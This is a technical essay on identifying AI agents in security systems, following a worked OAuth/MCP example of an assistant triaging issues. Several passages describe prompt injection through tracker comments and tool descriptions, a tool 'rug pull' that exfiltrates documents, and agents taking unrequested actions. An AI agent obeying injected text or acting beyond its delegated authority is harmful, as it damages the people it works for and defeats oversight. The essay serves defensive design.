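# Separating software, instance, context, credential and principal in AI agent security

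## What "who is acting" can mean when an agent makes a request

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may read files, query a database, send messages or make payments. Most of these actions involve a request to another computer, and whoever runs that computer needs a way to decide which requests to grant. Computer security divides this decision into authentication, which checks that a party is who it appears to be, and authorization, which determines what that party may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), combines the two into one question that any service has to answer, which is whether this agent may take this action for this person or organisation now.

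When an agent makes a request, "this agent" can refer to at least five things. It can mean the software, which is the model and the program around it, or a single running copy of that software, of which there may be thousands. It can also mean that copy in the state its inputs have put it in, since a model that has just read a hostile web page may behave quite differently from one that has not. It can mean whoever holds the key or token sent with the request, or the person the agent works for. Most requests have the same harmless explanation whichever of the five is meant, so designers can treat them as one thing for years before the differences matter.

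### One request, from instruction to decision

*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposed internet standard, gives an example in which Alice uses an AI assistant to triage issues in the project tracker she uses. A company, the agent platform, operates the assistant, and someone else owns the tracker.

The assistant is part model and part ordinary program. The model takes in text and produces text. The ordinary program, called the harness, feeds the model its text, runs the tool calls that the model produces, and keeps the records. When the model writes a call to update issue 4711, the tracker changes only after the harness turns the call into a network request and sends it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of this sort, with a memory and a set of tools alongside the model.

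Alice could give the assistant her tracker password. People once did this when they wanted one program to use their account with another, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems it caused. The program had to store the password, typically in clear text. It got more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which revoked access for all the others too.

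OAuth, a standard edited by Hardt, replaces the password with an access token, a time-limited credential that sets what its presenter may do at a given service. The standard defines four roles. Alice is the resource owner, who can grant access. The platform's assistant is the OAuth client, an application whose running copies all share one registered identifier (the client_id). The authorization server checks requests for access, obtains Alice's approval and issues tokens. The resource server holds the data and checks the token with each request.

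In Alice's case the resource server is a program in front of the tracker that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to tools. The roles carry over directly. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an MCP server that requires authorization is an OAuth resource server, and the component that connects to it on the assistant's side is an OAuth client. Put together, the request runs like this:

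1. Alice tells the assistant to triage the open issues. The platform contacts the tracker's server without a token. The server returns an error (HTTP status 401) with an address where the platform can find out which authorization server to use.
2. The platform opens Alice's browser at the authorization server. She logs in there, so the platform never handles her password, and approves access to read projects and write issues. Her browser goes back to the platform carrying a short code.
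3. The platform starts a session to do the work, which McGuinness labels sess-9f2c, and gives it a cryptographic key of its own. The session trades the code for an access token. With the code it sends a statement, signed by the platform, of which session it is and which model it runs: "atlas", version 7.3.
4. The harness gives the model its standing instructions, a list of tools and Alice's message. The model produces a tool call. The harness sends the call to the tracker's server along with the token and a fresh signature from the session's key.
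5. The server authenticates the request. It checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that the authorization server issued it for this server in particular, and that the signature fits the key. Then comes authorization. If the token does not cover writing issues, the server refuses with a different error (403). It may also apply rules of its own: McGuinness imagines a tracker that lets only version 7 or later of the model change issues.
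6. The server updates issue 4711 and logs that Alice, via session sess-9f2c running atlas 7.3, made the change. The harness passes the result to the model as more text, and the model produces its next call.

The token in the example lasts thirty minutes, and steps 4 to 6 may repeat many times before it expires.

The browser approval, the token and the server's checks on it are ordinary OAuth, but the signed statement in step 3 is McGuinness's own proposal, an individual draft with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft it builds on, McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), has already been replaced by a successor. Without something like the signed statement, the tracker's server can trace the request to the platform's client_id but gets no help in telling one session from another.

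### The five identities

| Identity | Question it answers | In Alice's request |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Which model, harness, system prompt and tool definitions did the operator deploy, in which versions? | The assistant, running atlas 7.3 |
| Instance | Which running copy made the request? | Session sess-9f2c |
| Context | What has that copy taken in while running? | Alice's message, the issues and comments it has read, the results of earlier calls |
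| Credential | Which secret, key or token came with the request, and who is able to use it? | The access token and the session's key |
| Principal | On whose behalf, and with whose authority, does the agent act? | Alice |

The system prompt in the first row is the standing text that an operator puts before every conversation. Security engineers often use "principal" for any authenticated party, including the agent, but in the narrower sense it means Alice or her employer, never the agent working for her.

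The table omits the client_id because it identifies a registration, which is none of the five. The platform can change the model, rewrite the system prompt and run ten thousand sessions under the same client_id, which is roughly why South calls a bare client ID an uninformative identity for an agent.

The token in McGuinness's example contains Alice's address, the session's identifier and a fingerprint of the session's key, so it covers the principal, instance and credential in the table. It covers software only in part, because it includes the model's name and version but not the system prompt or the tools. It contains nothing about context. If a stranger left a comment in the tracker that made the assistant close issues Alice wanted open (an attack known as prompt injection), the log entry for each closure would look exactly like the entry for a change she asked for. McGuinness concedes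 that instance identity does not restrain a compromised agent within the access it already has.

Much of both software and context reaches the model as text, so the two need a clear dividing line. Whatever the operator fixed when deploying the agent is software, and whatever accumulates while the agent runs is context. The system prompt is therefore software, although the model reads it much as it reads Alice's message. Notes that the assistant saved last week and loads today are context, even though they are in place before Alice types anything. Tool descriptions can be either. A list that the operator shipped with the assistant is software, but a description that the harness downloads from the tracker's server mid-session is context, and the operator may never have seen it. Attackers use this route, and Kim and colleagues list malicious text in tool names and descriptions as a separate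 attack vector. If the operator swaps the model mid-session, that counts as a new deployment and the software identity changes.

An operator can review, number and sign the things it deploys before anything runs, but it cannot do this for text that arrives later. This practical difference is a reason to draw the line at deployment, though one could draw it elsewhere.

The reason for keeping five identities instead of two or three is that each can change while the other four stay put.

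| What changes | How it could happen to Alice's assistant | What carries on as before |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The platform upgrades the model behind sess-9f2c from atlas 7.3 to 7.4 in mid-task | The same session, with the same conversation and an unexpired token, still working for Alice |
| Instance | The platform duplicates the session, with its conversation, key and token, to get through the issues faster | Everything except the number of copies, until the two read different things |
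| Context | The assistant opens an issue and reads a stranger's comment | The model, the session, the token and Alice's authority |
| Credential | The platform moves the session to another machine, gives it a new key and obtains a new token | The session keeps its identifier, its conversation, its model and its user |
| Principal | Alice goes on leave, and the platform reassigns the running job to Bob in its own records | The session, its conversation and even the token, which still has Alice's name in it |

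Some of these cases are routine and others are mistakes. Changing the key, as in the fourth row, is routine, and McGuinness designed the session identifier to persist when it happens. The duplicate in the second row is poor practice, since McGuinness's scheme gives every session its own key, but sharing credentials is common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys (fixed secret strings that a program sends with its requests). In the last row, the token names the wrong person, and the tracker's server cannot detect the error.

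### Why one answer used to be enough

A script that copies a company's files to a backup server every night is one program, running as one process, with one password in a configuration file and one department that owns it. Asking whether the software, instance, context, credential or principal is acting would be pedantic, because identifying any one of them identifies the other four. The software is fixed, so an administrator who knows which program is running knows what it will do with the password, and the files it copies don't change what it does next.

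In Hardt's example of a web application, a printing service fetches a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. The user and the service are different parties, and OAuth exists to keep them distinct. The service does what its developers wrote, and the user directs it by pressing buttons and filling in forms, which South describes as a clear and auditable grant of intent. It makes little difference which copy of the service handled the order, because every copy would have handled it the same way. The user's name and the client_id together were therefore a decent approximation of who was acting.

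Before OAuth 2.0 was final, Richer (2010) proposed extra parameters to distinguish several copies of one client that the same user had authorized, with the stated purpose of aiding the user experience. Hostile data could also take over an ordinary program, but generally only through a bug that developers could fix.

Copies matter more with agents because a platform registers once and then runs an instance for every user session, task or delegated workflow, all under the same client_id. Two instances of identical software may have read different things, so an attacker can influence one without influencing the other. *Client instances are actors not new clients*, a post on McGuinness's blog, describes a company that can see that its planning agent acted for Alice but not which running copy it was. When something goes wrong, the company does not know whether to cut off one instance or disable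 the whole application.

Agents also choose their own actions. Developers write most of a conventional program's workflow in advance, whereas in the more flexible agents that Kim and colleagues survey, the model determines the sequence of steps as it goes. This makes an agent's requests hard to predict from the software's name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that binding a credential to an application's name is therefore no longer enough for access control, because the agent decides which operation seems relevant.

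The deepest change, I think most engineers would agree, is in the inputs.

A language model receives its standing instructions, Alice's request and the tracker's comments as text through one channel, and nothing reliably marks which parts are instructions to follow and which are material to work on. South adds that users now instruct agents by forwarding a long email thread or uploading a scanned invoice, so even an honest request mixes the two. A stranger's comment can therefore determine what the assistant does next, even if the harness has no bug and nobody has stolen a token.

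OAuth lets a program act for one person with some of that person's permissions, but an agent may now take requests from several people. South describes a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the finance chief can, and it may repeat the figures to everyone in the channel.

*Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*, another post on McGuinness's blog, points out that a token's "sub" (subject) field may identify the user who approved the access, a program acting for itself, or an AI agent acting for someone else. A server that reads only this field cannot determine which of these it identifies.

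### Other ways of dividing the question

Recent guidance agrees that one identity is not enough, but not on how many are needed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues against giving agents service accounts, the standing accounts companies set up for programs, because these tend to have long-lived credentials and permissions that nobody reviews. It recommends instead that an agent have, among other things, its own short-lived identity and a separate delegation that states the human principal and the limits of the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says operators should be able to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists more items in its identity record, including the instance, the operator, the authorizing human or process, the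 available tools and the period of validity. None of these schemes treats context as a separate item. The closest is the last item in that identity record, evidence for reconstructing the agent's later actions.

Otsuka and colleagues offer the most explicit taxonomy. They separate four types of non-human identity because, they argue, conflating them leads to mismatched solutions. The model type is the trained artifact, with its weights, architecture and training history. The agent type is a configured deployment, with a system prompt, a persona and a set of permitted tools. The workload type is the running process or container. The delegated type is authority derived from a person or organisation, typically as an OAuth token.

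Two of these fit the five identities fairly well. The model type falls inside software, though the finer division is better for some purposes, because one company often trains the model and another writes the system prompt. A fault in the weights affects every customer, while a fault in the prompt affects only one. The workload type is close to the instance, but a process is not the same as a session. When McGuinness's platform moves sess-9f2c to another machine, the same session continues in a new process. A single process can also serve many sessions at once.

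The two schemes differ most in how they define the agent type. Otsuka and colleagues include the system prompt, tools, runtime state and assigned credentials, so their agent type combines software, context and credential. They remark that most identity-related vulnerabilities arise at this level, which is less surprising given how much it contains. These vulnerabilities call for different repairs: redeploying the software after someone tampers with the system prompt, discarding the session after a hostile comment, and revoking a stolen token.

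According to the paper itself, the delegated type is not a peer of the other three, since a model, an agent or a workload can each carry a delegated grant. The delegated type also combines the principal with the credential. If a thief copies and uses a token that works for anyone who has it, the thief acts with Alice's authority but not on her wishes.

Otsuka and colleagues give context no type of its own, although one of their cases depends on it. In that case, an attacker hijacks an agent mid-session through text in its inputs. The token is correctly signed, the model matches its recorded fingerprint, and every check passes. Only the context has changed, while the software, instance, credential and principal are the same as before. Otsuka and colleagues explain that current methods authenticate the "container" and not the "content", which for them includes the model's weights, the system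 prompt and the intent behind the next tool call. The weights and prompt should be separated from that intent because they are fixed at deployment, so a trusted party could in principle vouch for them in advance. The next tool call depends on what the agent has read since the session began, which no certificate from the start of the session can cover.

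## Establishing which software is running

Suppose the owner of the project tracker wants to admit Alice's assistant only in a configuration that the tracker's security team has reviewed. The team can't look inside the agent platform's computers, so it needs a compact description of what runs there and a reason to believe it. The description is mostly bookkeeping:

1. The operator lists every part that shapes what the agent does. Usually these are the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the harness, the system prompt, the tool definitions (the name, description and input format that the model reads for each tool) and any installed skills, which are packages of instructions and code that the harness loads for particular tasks.
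2. The operator fixes a version of each part. "The latest model" is not a version.
3. The operator measures each part by computing a hash of it or checking a signature on it.
4. An attester, meaning a party whose word the tracker accepts, signs a statement containing the measurements.
5. The authorization server or the tracker compares them with a list of approved measurements.

The list in step 1 can easily be too short. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, also count retrieval systems, misuse classifiers, inference settings, serving software and hardware among the things that can change a system's behaviour. A list with all of these might change every day, and reviewers would stop reading it. A workable rule is to include anything the operator would want reviewed before it changes.

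### Exact code and its publisher

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a fingerprint that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same fingerprint. Two parties can therefore confirm that they hold the same file by comparing fingerprints, even if the file is a model of several hundred gigabytes.

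Version names identify code less reliably than hashes do. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that in the version-control system Git, a branch name moves to newer code by design, and a tag such as "release 7.3" stays put only by convention, because someone can move or delete it. A commit hash always identifies the same content because Git computes it from that content. With compiled programs, reviewers read the source code but the operator runs the compiled result, and two compilations of the same source may differ. A reproducible build always gives bit-for-bit identical output from the same input, so a reviewer can rebuild the harness and compare its hash with that of the one in production.

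A digital signature identifies a file's publisher. The publisher hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed this exact file. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype that does this for model weights. When fine-tuning ends, the build system hashes the saved weights and signs the hash through Sigstore, a service for signing software. The serving machine recomputes the hash, checks the signature and its entry in a public log, and checks the attached metadata against policy. It loads the model only if every check passes.

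A rule that accepts anything the platform has signed admits new releases without further work, but it also admits old releases with known vulnerabilities, because their signatures are still valid. A rule that accepts only one hash blocks those old releases, but it also blocks urgent fixes until somebody approves them.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to the Model Context Protocol that uses both checks to guard against a "rug pull", in which a provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. In the paper's example, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that fetches pictures. Weeks later, the provider alters it to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds, but keeps the same name and version number.

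Under ETDI, the provider signs each tool definition, including its description, formats, version and required permissions. The client software first checks the signature, which stops a stranger from impersonating a trusted tool by copying its name and description. It then compares the definition's hash with the one it stored when the user approved the tool, and asks for approval again if the content has changed under the same version number. The signature check alone would not catch such a change, because the provider who made it also holds the signing key.

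A signed definition may not reveal the change in the wallpaper example, because the provider changes the code on its server and could leave the definition alone. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the server's interface contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts. However, a server can start handling the same requests differently without changing any hash. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the scheme is feasible and gave a theoretical argument for its security, but did not measure any attacks. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that such signed definitions identify a tool and declare its permissions, while the services themselves have to enforce the limits.

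### One changed tool description

Alice's assistant ships with a tool called close_issue. Its description reads "Closes an issue. Use only when the user asks." An engineer at the platform changes the second sentence to "Use when an issue looks like a duplicate." The code that closes issues does not change.

The operator computes one hash for each part and then a configuration hash over all of them:

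H(config) = SHA-256( h(weights) ‖ h(harness) ‖ h(prompt) ‖ h(tools) ‖ h(skills) )

Here ‖ means joining the fingerprints end to end in a fixed order. With invented fingerprints, cut to six characters, the change looks like this:

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3fa91c | 3fa91c |
| Harness | b07e42 | b07e42 |
| System prompt | 91d5c8 | 91d5c8 |
| Tool definitions | 6e20fb | **c4871a** |
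| Installed skills | 07bb3d | 07bb3d |
| Configuration | d13b67 | **58f0e9** |

A tracker that compares only the weights and the harness hash would detect no change, although the assistant may now close issues that Alice wanted open. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that pick up new tools while running: the program file stays the same, so measuring only the program misses the agent's new capabilities. The separate hashes are still worth keeping, because the configuration hash shows that something changed but not which part.

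The software that computes these hashes has to write the definitions in one canonical form, with fixed field order and spacing, or a harmless reordering will look like a new configuration. It also has to hash the text that the model receives. Tool descriptions that the harness downloads from the tracker mid-session are context, so a measurement made at deployment can't cover them. The operator can check them separately by storing the hash of a reviewed description, comparing the hash of every download with it, and withholding the tool if they differ. ETDI's client works in a similar way, but the user reviews the description.

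### Tokens that depend on the configuration

In *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025), an agent can get a token only if its configuration hash matches the registered one. At deployment, the operator registers each agent with the authorization server, which stores a hash of the agent's prompt, configuration, and the names, signatures and descriptions of its tools. When the agent needs to call a service, a small library inside its process recomputes the hash and sends it with the token request. The server also checks that the request fits a registered workflow before issuing the token. The token contains the hash but not the prompt, so a service can check the configuration without reading it.

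Goswami tested this on a system of four agents that finds and patches vulnerable software packages. Goswami reports that a catalogue of threats worked against ordinary OAuth tokens, and that the new design then blocked all of them, but leaves the full results to a later journal article. *Agentic JWT Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), an updated draft of the standard, refers readers to a companion research paper for the experimental validation.

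The design has some weak points, most of which Goswami acknowledges. The checksum covers the prompt template but not the values filled in at run time, and Goswami concedes that legitimate values are hard to distinguish from injected instructions. The operator has to register an agent again whenever its prompt, tools or settings change. Anyone with a copy of the agent's source can compute the checksum, so the server also requires the application's ordinary credentials.

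A more serious problem is that the measuring library runs on the operator's machine and reports its own hash, so an attacker who replaced it could make the replacement send the expected hash. Goswami offers hardware attestation as an optional remedy.

Zhou's scheme puts a hash of the agent's tool list in its certificate and checks it at every access, whereas Goswami's checks when it issues a token. The verifier refuses access if the current list gives a different hash. New messages or memories don't affect the result. The list contains a hash of the code for each open-source tool but only a hash of the public description for each closed-source one, so a closed-source provider could replace the code without the check detecting it.

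In tests with 5 to 20 agents and real model calls, Zhou's system detected seven attack scenarios with no false alarms and less than 0.02% overhead. Zhou designed both the scenarios and the defence, so the results are stronger evidence that the checks work as intended than that other attacks would fail.

### Who reports the measurement

If the agent platform computes a hash and sends it to the tracker, the tracker has only the platform's word for it. Hardware attestation reduces this dependence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that isolates code so that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the aim as proving to someone who can't inspect the machine that it is running the expected program and not a modified one. With the binding that *The Proxy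 Knows Too Much* (2026) describes, it works as follows:

1. The verifier, here the authorization server, sends a fresh random number.
2. The processor hashes the code that it has loaded into the protected region. This hash is the measurement.
3. The protected code supplies the random number and its own public key for the connection. The hardware platform signs these together with the measurement.
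4. The verifier checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and checks the random number. It then talks only to the holder of that public key.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old statement, and the key prevents a dishonest operator from showing a statement from one machine while connecting the verifier to another.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* cautions that attestation establishes which code is running, not whether the code is harmless. Reviewers still have to audit the source and build it reproducibly, or the measurement identifies code that nobody has examined. If the harness loads the system prompt and tools after the processor has measured the harness, the attestation does not cover them unless the harness hashes them too.

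Measuring billions of weights also takes time. *AttestLLM* (2025), a scheme for models running on a user's own device, checks a random sample of the model's layers in each round. If an attacker altered one of 32 layers and each round reliably checked four, a single round would miss the change seven times in eight, but twenty independent rounds would all miss it only about 7% of the time.

McGuinness's instance profile, the proposal behind Alice's example, distinguishes three levels of assurance by who the attester is and what evidence it has.

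| Level | Where the evidence comes from | How the report could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's own word | The platform's control system, which starts and supervises its agents | The platform is careless or dishonest |
| Hardware | A trusted execution environment, whose evidence the attester includes | The hardware protection fails, or the measurement leaves out the part that changed |
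| Independent party | An organisation other than the platform operator, such as a company attesting agents that it runs on someone else's platform | That organisation makes a mistake or cannot see what is actually running |

These three methods have no strict order of strength. An outside attester has less reason to report in the platform's favor, but without measurements it may only be repeating what the platform told it. Hardware can supply the measurements, so a careful deployment might want both.

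Alice's tracker has the first level of assurance. The platform's control system states that the session runs atlas 7.3, and McGuinness says services must not treat such a claim as independently verified. The assurance is weaker still for an agent on a user's laptop, because the attester confirms that it issued the session to a logged-in account and tied it to a key, but not that the laptop is sound.

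### A model swapped after attestation

An attestation describes the software at the moment the attester issues it. In McGuinness's example, the platform's signed statement expires after five minutes, but the access token that the server issues based on it lasts thirty minutes.

Suppose the platform runs short of capacity two minutes into the token's life and moves the session to atlas 6.9, which is below the tracker's minimum version for changing issues. The token still contains "7.3", so the tracker keeps accepting changes for another 28 minutes. The draft requires the platform to issue a fresh statement before the session obtains further tokens, but the authorization server cannot detect a platform that fails to do so. If the server renews access from its stored records without asking for a new statement, the next token will also contain the old version number. McGuinness also notes that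 some attesters issue statements that last for hours or days.

The draft recommends short-lived statements, a new statement at each renewal, and token lifetimes that are short compared with the time between the platform's model changes. With these measures, a claim can still be wrong, but for less time. Even an accurate claim covers only the main model configured for the session, and the rules allow the platform to send individual operations to other models. The log entry for issue 4711 therefore does not establish that atlas 7.3 wrote that call.

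### Models that someone else hosts

Many operators rent their model from a provider. They can hash their own harness, prompt and tools, but they have only a name for the model, not its weights. The configuration hash therefore identifies the software only as reliably as that name identifies the weights.

Providers change the software behind a model name. In April 2025, as Ristea and Mavroudis recount, OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, and OpenAI reversed the change within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their results still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis also collected 69,600 observations of the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returns with its answers, across six model names over two months. None of the names reliably identified a single configuration, not even the dated ones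 that OpenAI presents as fixed snapshots. A new fingerprint may reflect a change in the serving software rather than the weights, but the customer can't tell which.

A host may also substitute a different model on purpose. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), hosts may do this to save money by running a smaller model, or the same one at lower numerical precision, or to relieve an overloaded server by rerouting requests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Honest hosts also alter a model's output through their choice of settings, so this finding does not prove that the 11 services committed fraud.

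*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish model substitution from honest variation using only the returned text. An auditor with a copy of the advertised model measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had produced it. Honest choices, such as a different sampling temperature or a default system prompt, tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method first fits a single temperature to correct for the shift. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected, and raises an alarm if there are more of them than honest configurations produce.

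The test used 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, and had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a host secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, calibrated on the same variation in honest services, did not detect any substitutions.

For access control, the audit's failures matter more than its average performance. It easily caught substitutes from a different model family but had the most trouble with the previous release of the same model. In one setting with ordinary user requests, it almost never caught that older release at a 10% rate, and caught it only 7% of the time at a 25% rate. A customer who wants to exclude an outdated version therefore needs the distinction that is hardest to make from the text.

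This audit also needs the weights, so it works only for models whose developers publish them. For closed models, *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one, which can expose a dishonest reseller but not a change made by the developer. *AEX* (2026) proposes signing models' answers, but states that a signature does not prove which weights the provider used or that the provider added no hidden prompt. It also states that a dishonest signer defeats the scheme.

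Zhou proposes replaying recorded requests and looking for differences, as a substitute for hardware. If a fraction ε of answers would fail the check, n independent replays will all pass with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. So if all n replays pass, we can conclude that ε is below 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 100 replays and α at 5%, the bound is about 3%. Replay is less useful for models that do not reproduce their own answers, and Zhou found a 5.8-fold spread in repeatability across nine models.

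Hardware attestation by the provider would be more direct. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes it as well suited to models that operators run themselves, but typically infeasible for large hosted services, because the provider would have to modify its serving systems.

### What an approved configuration justifies

The best use of software identity is to block versions with known flaws. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against the US government's vulnerability database. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. A second flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project steal data, including API keys, before the user agreed. A company could reasonably refuse access to any version older than 2.0.65.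 A hash doesn't show whether one version is older than another, so the company would need a trusted list that matches each hash to a version number.

Software identity also shows which software a security review covers. If a security team tested configuration d13b67, its findings apply to every agent with that configuration hash, and the team knows to review the configuration again when the hash changes to 58f0e9. With a hosted model, the findings are tied to the model's name and may become outdated without notice.

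Knowing which software an approved agent is running is a poor basis for predicting what it will do next. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different outputs even on the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee its behaviour. Rashidi cites measurements in which coding agents under realistic prompts took harmless actions nobody had asked for, at rates of up to 17.1%. A hash check would not have stopped those actions, because they required no change to the software.

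## Identifying one running instance

Every copy of an approved assistant passes the same software check, and all the platform's sessions share one client_id, so neither the check nor the client_id can distinguish Alice's session from anyone else's. Unless the token contains something more specific, the tracker's server treats them all as one caller. If one session gets stuck in a loop and sends a thousand requests a minute, the tracker's owner can either throttle the whole platform or accept the extra requests.

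In McGuinness's example, the company can't tell which copy of its planning agent sent 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The log doesn't show whether the call came from Alice's live session or from an old background job that had picked up a stored token. The company also can't tell whether the vendor's other customers are exposed.

This problem existed before agents. Microsoft's Office programs share a small set of registrations across millions of devices, and Microsoft tells the devices apart using its own internal signals, such as device identifiers. It can do this because it controls both the programs and the services they connect to. But the company that runs Alice's tracker is separate from the agent platform and has no access to the platform's internal signals.

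### Registering each instance as a client

One repair is to give every instance its own client_id. McGuinness estimates what this would involve for 1,000 hosted agents that each start five short-lived sub-agents (helpers that take on part of a task) every day:

1,000 × 5 × 365 = 1,825,000 registrations a year

That is about one every 17 seconds. Someone also has to delete each entry when the sub-agent finishes, and every authorization server the platform uses needs its own copy of the entry.

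If each instance were registered as its own client, an administrator would have to decide 5,000 times a day whether an application deserves some degree of trust. A modern database can easily handle a new entry every 17 seconds, but nobody can make that many decisions, and approving the registrations automatically would mean that nobody makes them. The tracker's owner would also find it harder to apply a rule such as "the assistant may write issues", because the rule applies to an application and she would see thousands of unfamiliar client_ids instead of the one she knows. McGuinness therefore keeps the client_id for the application and identifies the instance in another part of the token.

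### Checking a running process

Operators of large server systems faced a similar problem before agents existed. Their programs often start and stop on changing machines, and a password copied into each one tends to leak. Workload identity systems check the process itself instead of using a password. The best established is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). The WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is standardising the same model. Its *WIMSE Architecture* (2025) defines a workload as a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose.

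In a typical SPIFFE deployment, a process gets its identity as follows:

1. An administrator writes rules that connect facts about a process to an identifier. One rule might assign spiffe://agents.example/assistant/worker to any process that runs from the assistant's container image under a particular service account.
2. The platform starts a worker process for the assistant. The process has no password or key yet.
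3. The process asks a helper program on the same machine for an identity. The helper ignores any description that the process gives of itself. It asks the operating system and the container platform which process is calling, which account it runs under and which image it came from.
4. An issuing service compares these facts with the rules. If they match, it issues a short-lived certificate or signed token that contains the identifier, usually tied to a fresh key.
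5. The process gets a new credential before the old one expires. If the facts no longer match the rules, it gets none, and its access ends within the credential's lifetime.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in general terms in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They allow stronger evidence in steps 3 and 4, including hardware attestation and records of how the software was built. The evidence can also determine how long the credential lasts, so a process on a less trusted machine might have to renew it every few minutes.

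This solves only part of the problem for Alice's tracker. The rules match on attributes, so ten identical workers matching the same rule get the same identifier unless the platform arranges a separate one for each. A single worker may also serve many sessions. And the identifier may never reach the tracker. A process can log in to the authorization server with its SPIFFE credential instead of a client password, but the server then checks the SPIFFE identifier without copying it into the access token (McGuinness, 2026, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens*).

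WIMSE's charter covers runtime identity and excludes personal identity and static software identity, according to API Evangelist, a site that follows interface standards. An operator who adopts WIMSE still has to establish the principal and the software by other means.

### Putting the session in the token

McGuinness's agent instance profile adds the missing identifier, which it calls agent_instance_id. The attester, normally the platform's control system, mints it. The attester can use SPIFFE to establish which process it is dealing with, and then sign a statement in a form that OAuth servers accept. For Alice's session the scheme runs like this:

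1. When the platform registers as a client, it lists the attesters that may vouch for its instances and declares that it uses the profile.
2. Alice's job starts. The attester mints an identifier ending in sess-9f2c, under a web address that the attester controls.
3. The attester signs a statement containing the identifier, the client_id, the intended authorization server, the fingerprint of the session's key, a serial number and an expiry time.
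4. The session sends the statement with its token request. The authorization server checks that the platform listed this attester, that the signature is valid, and that the statement is unexpired and meant for this client and this server. It also checks that nobody has used the serial number before and that the key in the statement is the one that signed the request.
5. The server issues a token with Alice as the subject and the session as the actor.

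The server must refuse a request without a statement. Otherwise a session could omit the statement, obtain an ordinary token and be indistinguishable from the platform's other traffic. The profile exempts renewals, which the server can process from its stored records, and requests that come from the platform's control system rather than from an agent.

The list in step 1 limits the damage from a compromised attester. An attester can vouch only for clients that have listed it, so someone who steals one product's signing key can't invent instances of another product. This protection is weaker where clients publish their own registration details and nobody reviews them. In that case, McGuinness recommends that the authorization server keep its own list of recognised attesters.

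Alice's approval is less specific than the token because it covers the assistant as a client, not sess-9f2c in particular.

McGuinness's instance drafts are all still individual proposals, and the design keeps changing. The May 2026 version reused an existing OAuth parameter for the signed statement, and an appendix explained why it didn't define a new one, but McGuinness defined one in June. Implementers can expect to rename parameters as the drafts change.

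### Rules for the identifier

The attester has to keep the identifier unique, stable and independent of any key, and must never reassign it. The authorization server can check the signature on a statement, but, as McGuinness acknowledges, it can't check whether the attester follows these rules.

Each instance must have a **unique** identifier, even among different clients of the same attester. The easiest way to break this rule is to use a pool identifier, which the attester creates once for a group of workers and puts in every session's statement. If 500 sessions share a pool identifier and one of them reads a hostile comment and starts closing issues, the tracker can't stop that session without stopping the other 499. The problem is easy to miss because every signature is valid and every log entry contains an instance identifier. A tracker might notice a pool from signs such as dozens of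 keys in steady use under one identifier.

The identifier must stay the same throughout a session because the tracker counts requests and stores restrictions under it. If it changed halfway through, a session close to its rate limit would get a fresh allowance.

**An identifier is never reassigned.** Suppose the tracker blocks sess-9f2c on Monday, and on Tuesday the attester gives the same identifier to a session working for Bob. Bob's session can't do anything, and nobody on his side can see why. An investigator who searches the log finds two people's work under one identifier. The rule applies for as long as a retired identifier matters to an audit, which may be years. Long random identifiers are the simple way to comply, because the attester then doesn't need to remember which ones it has used.

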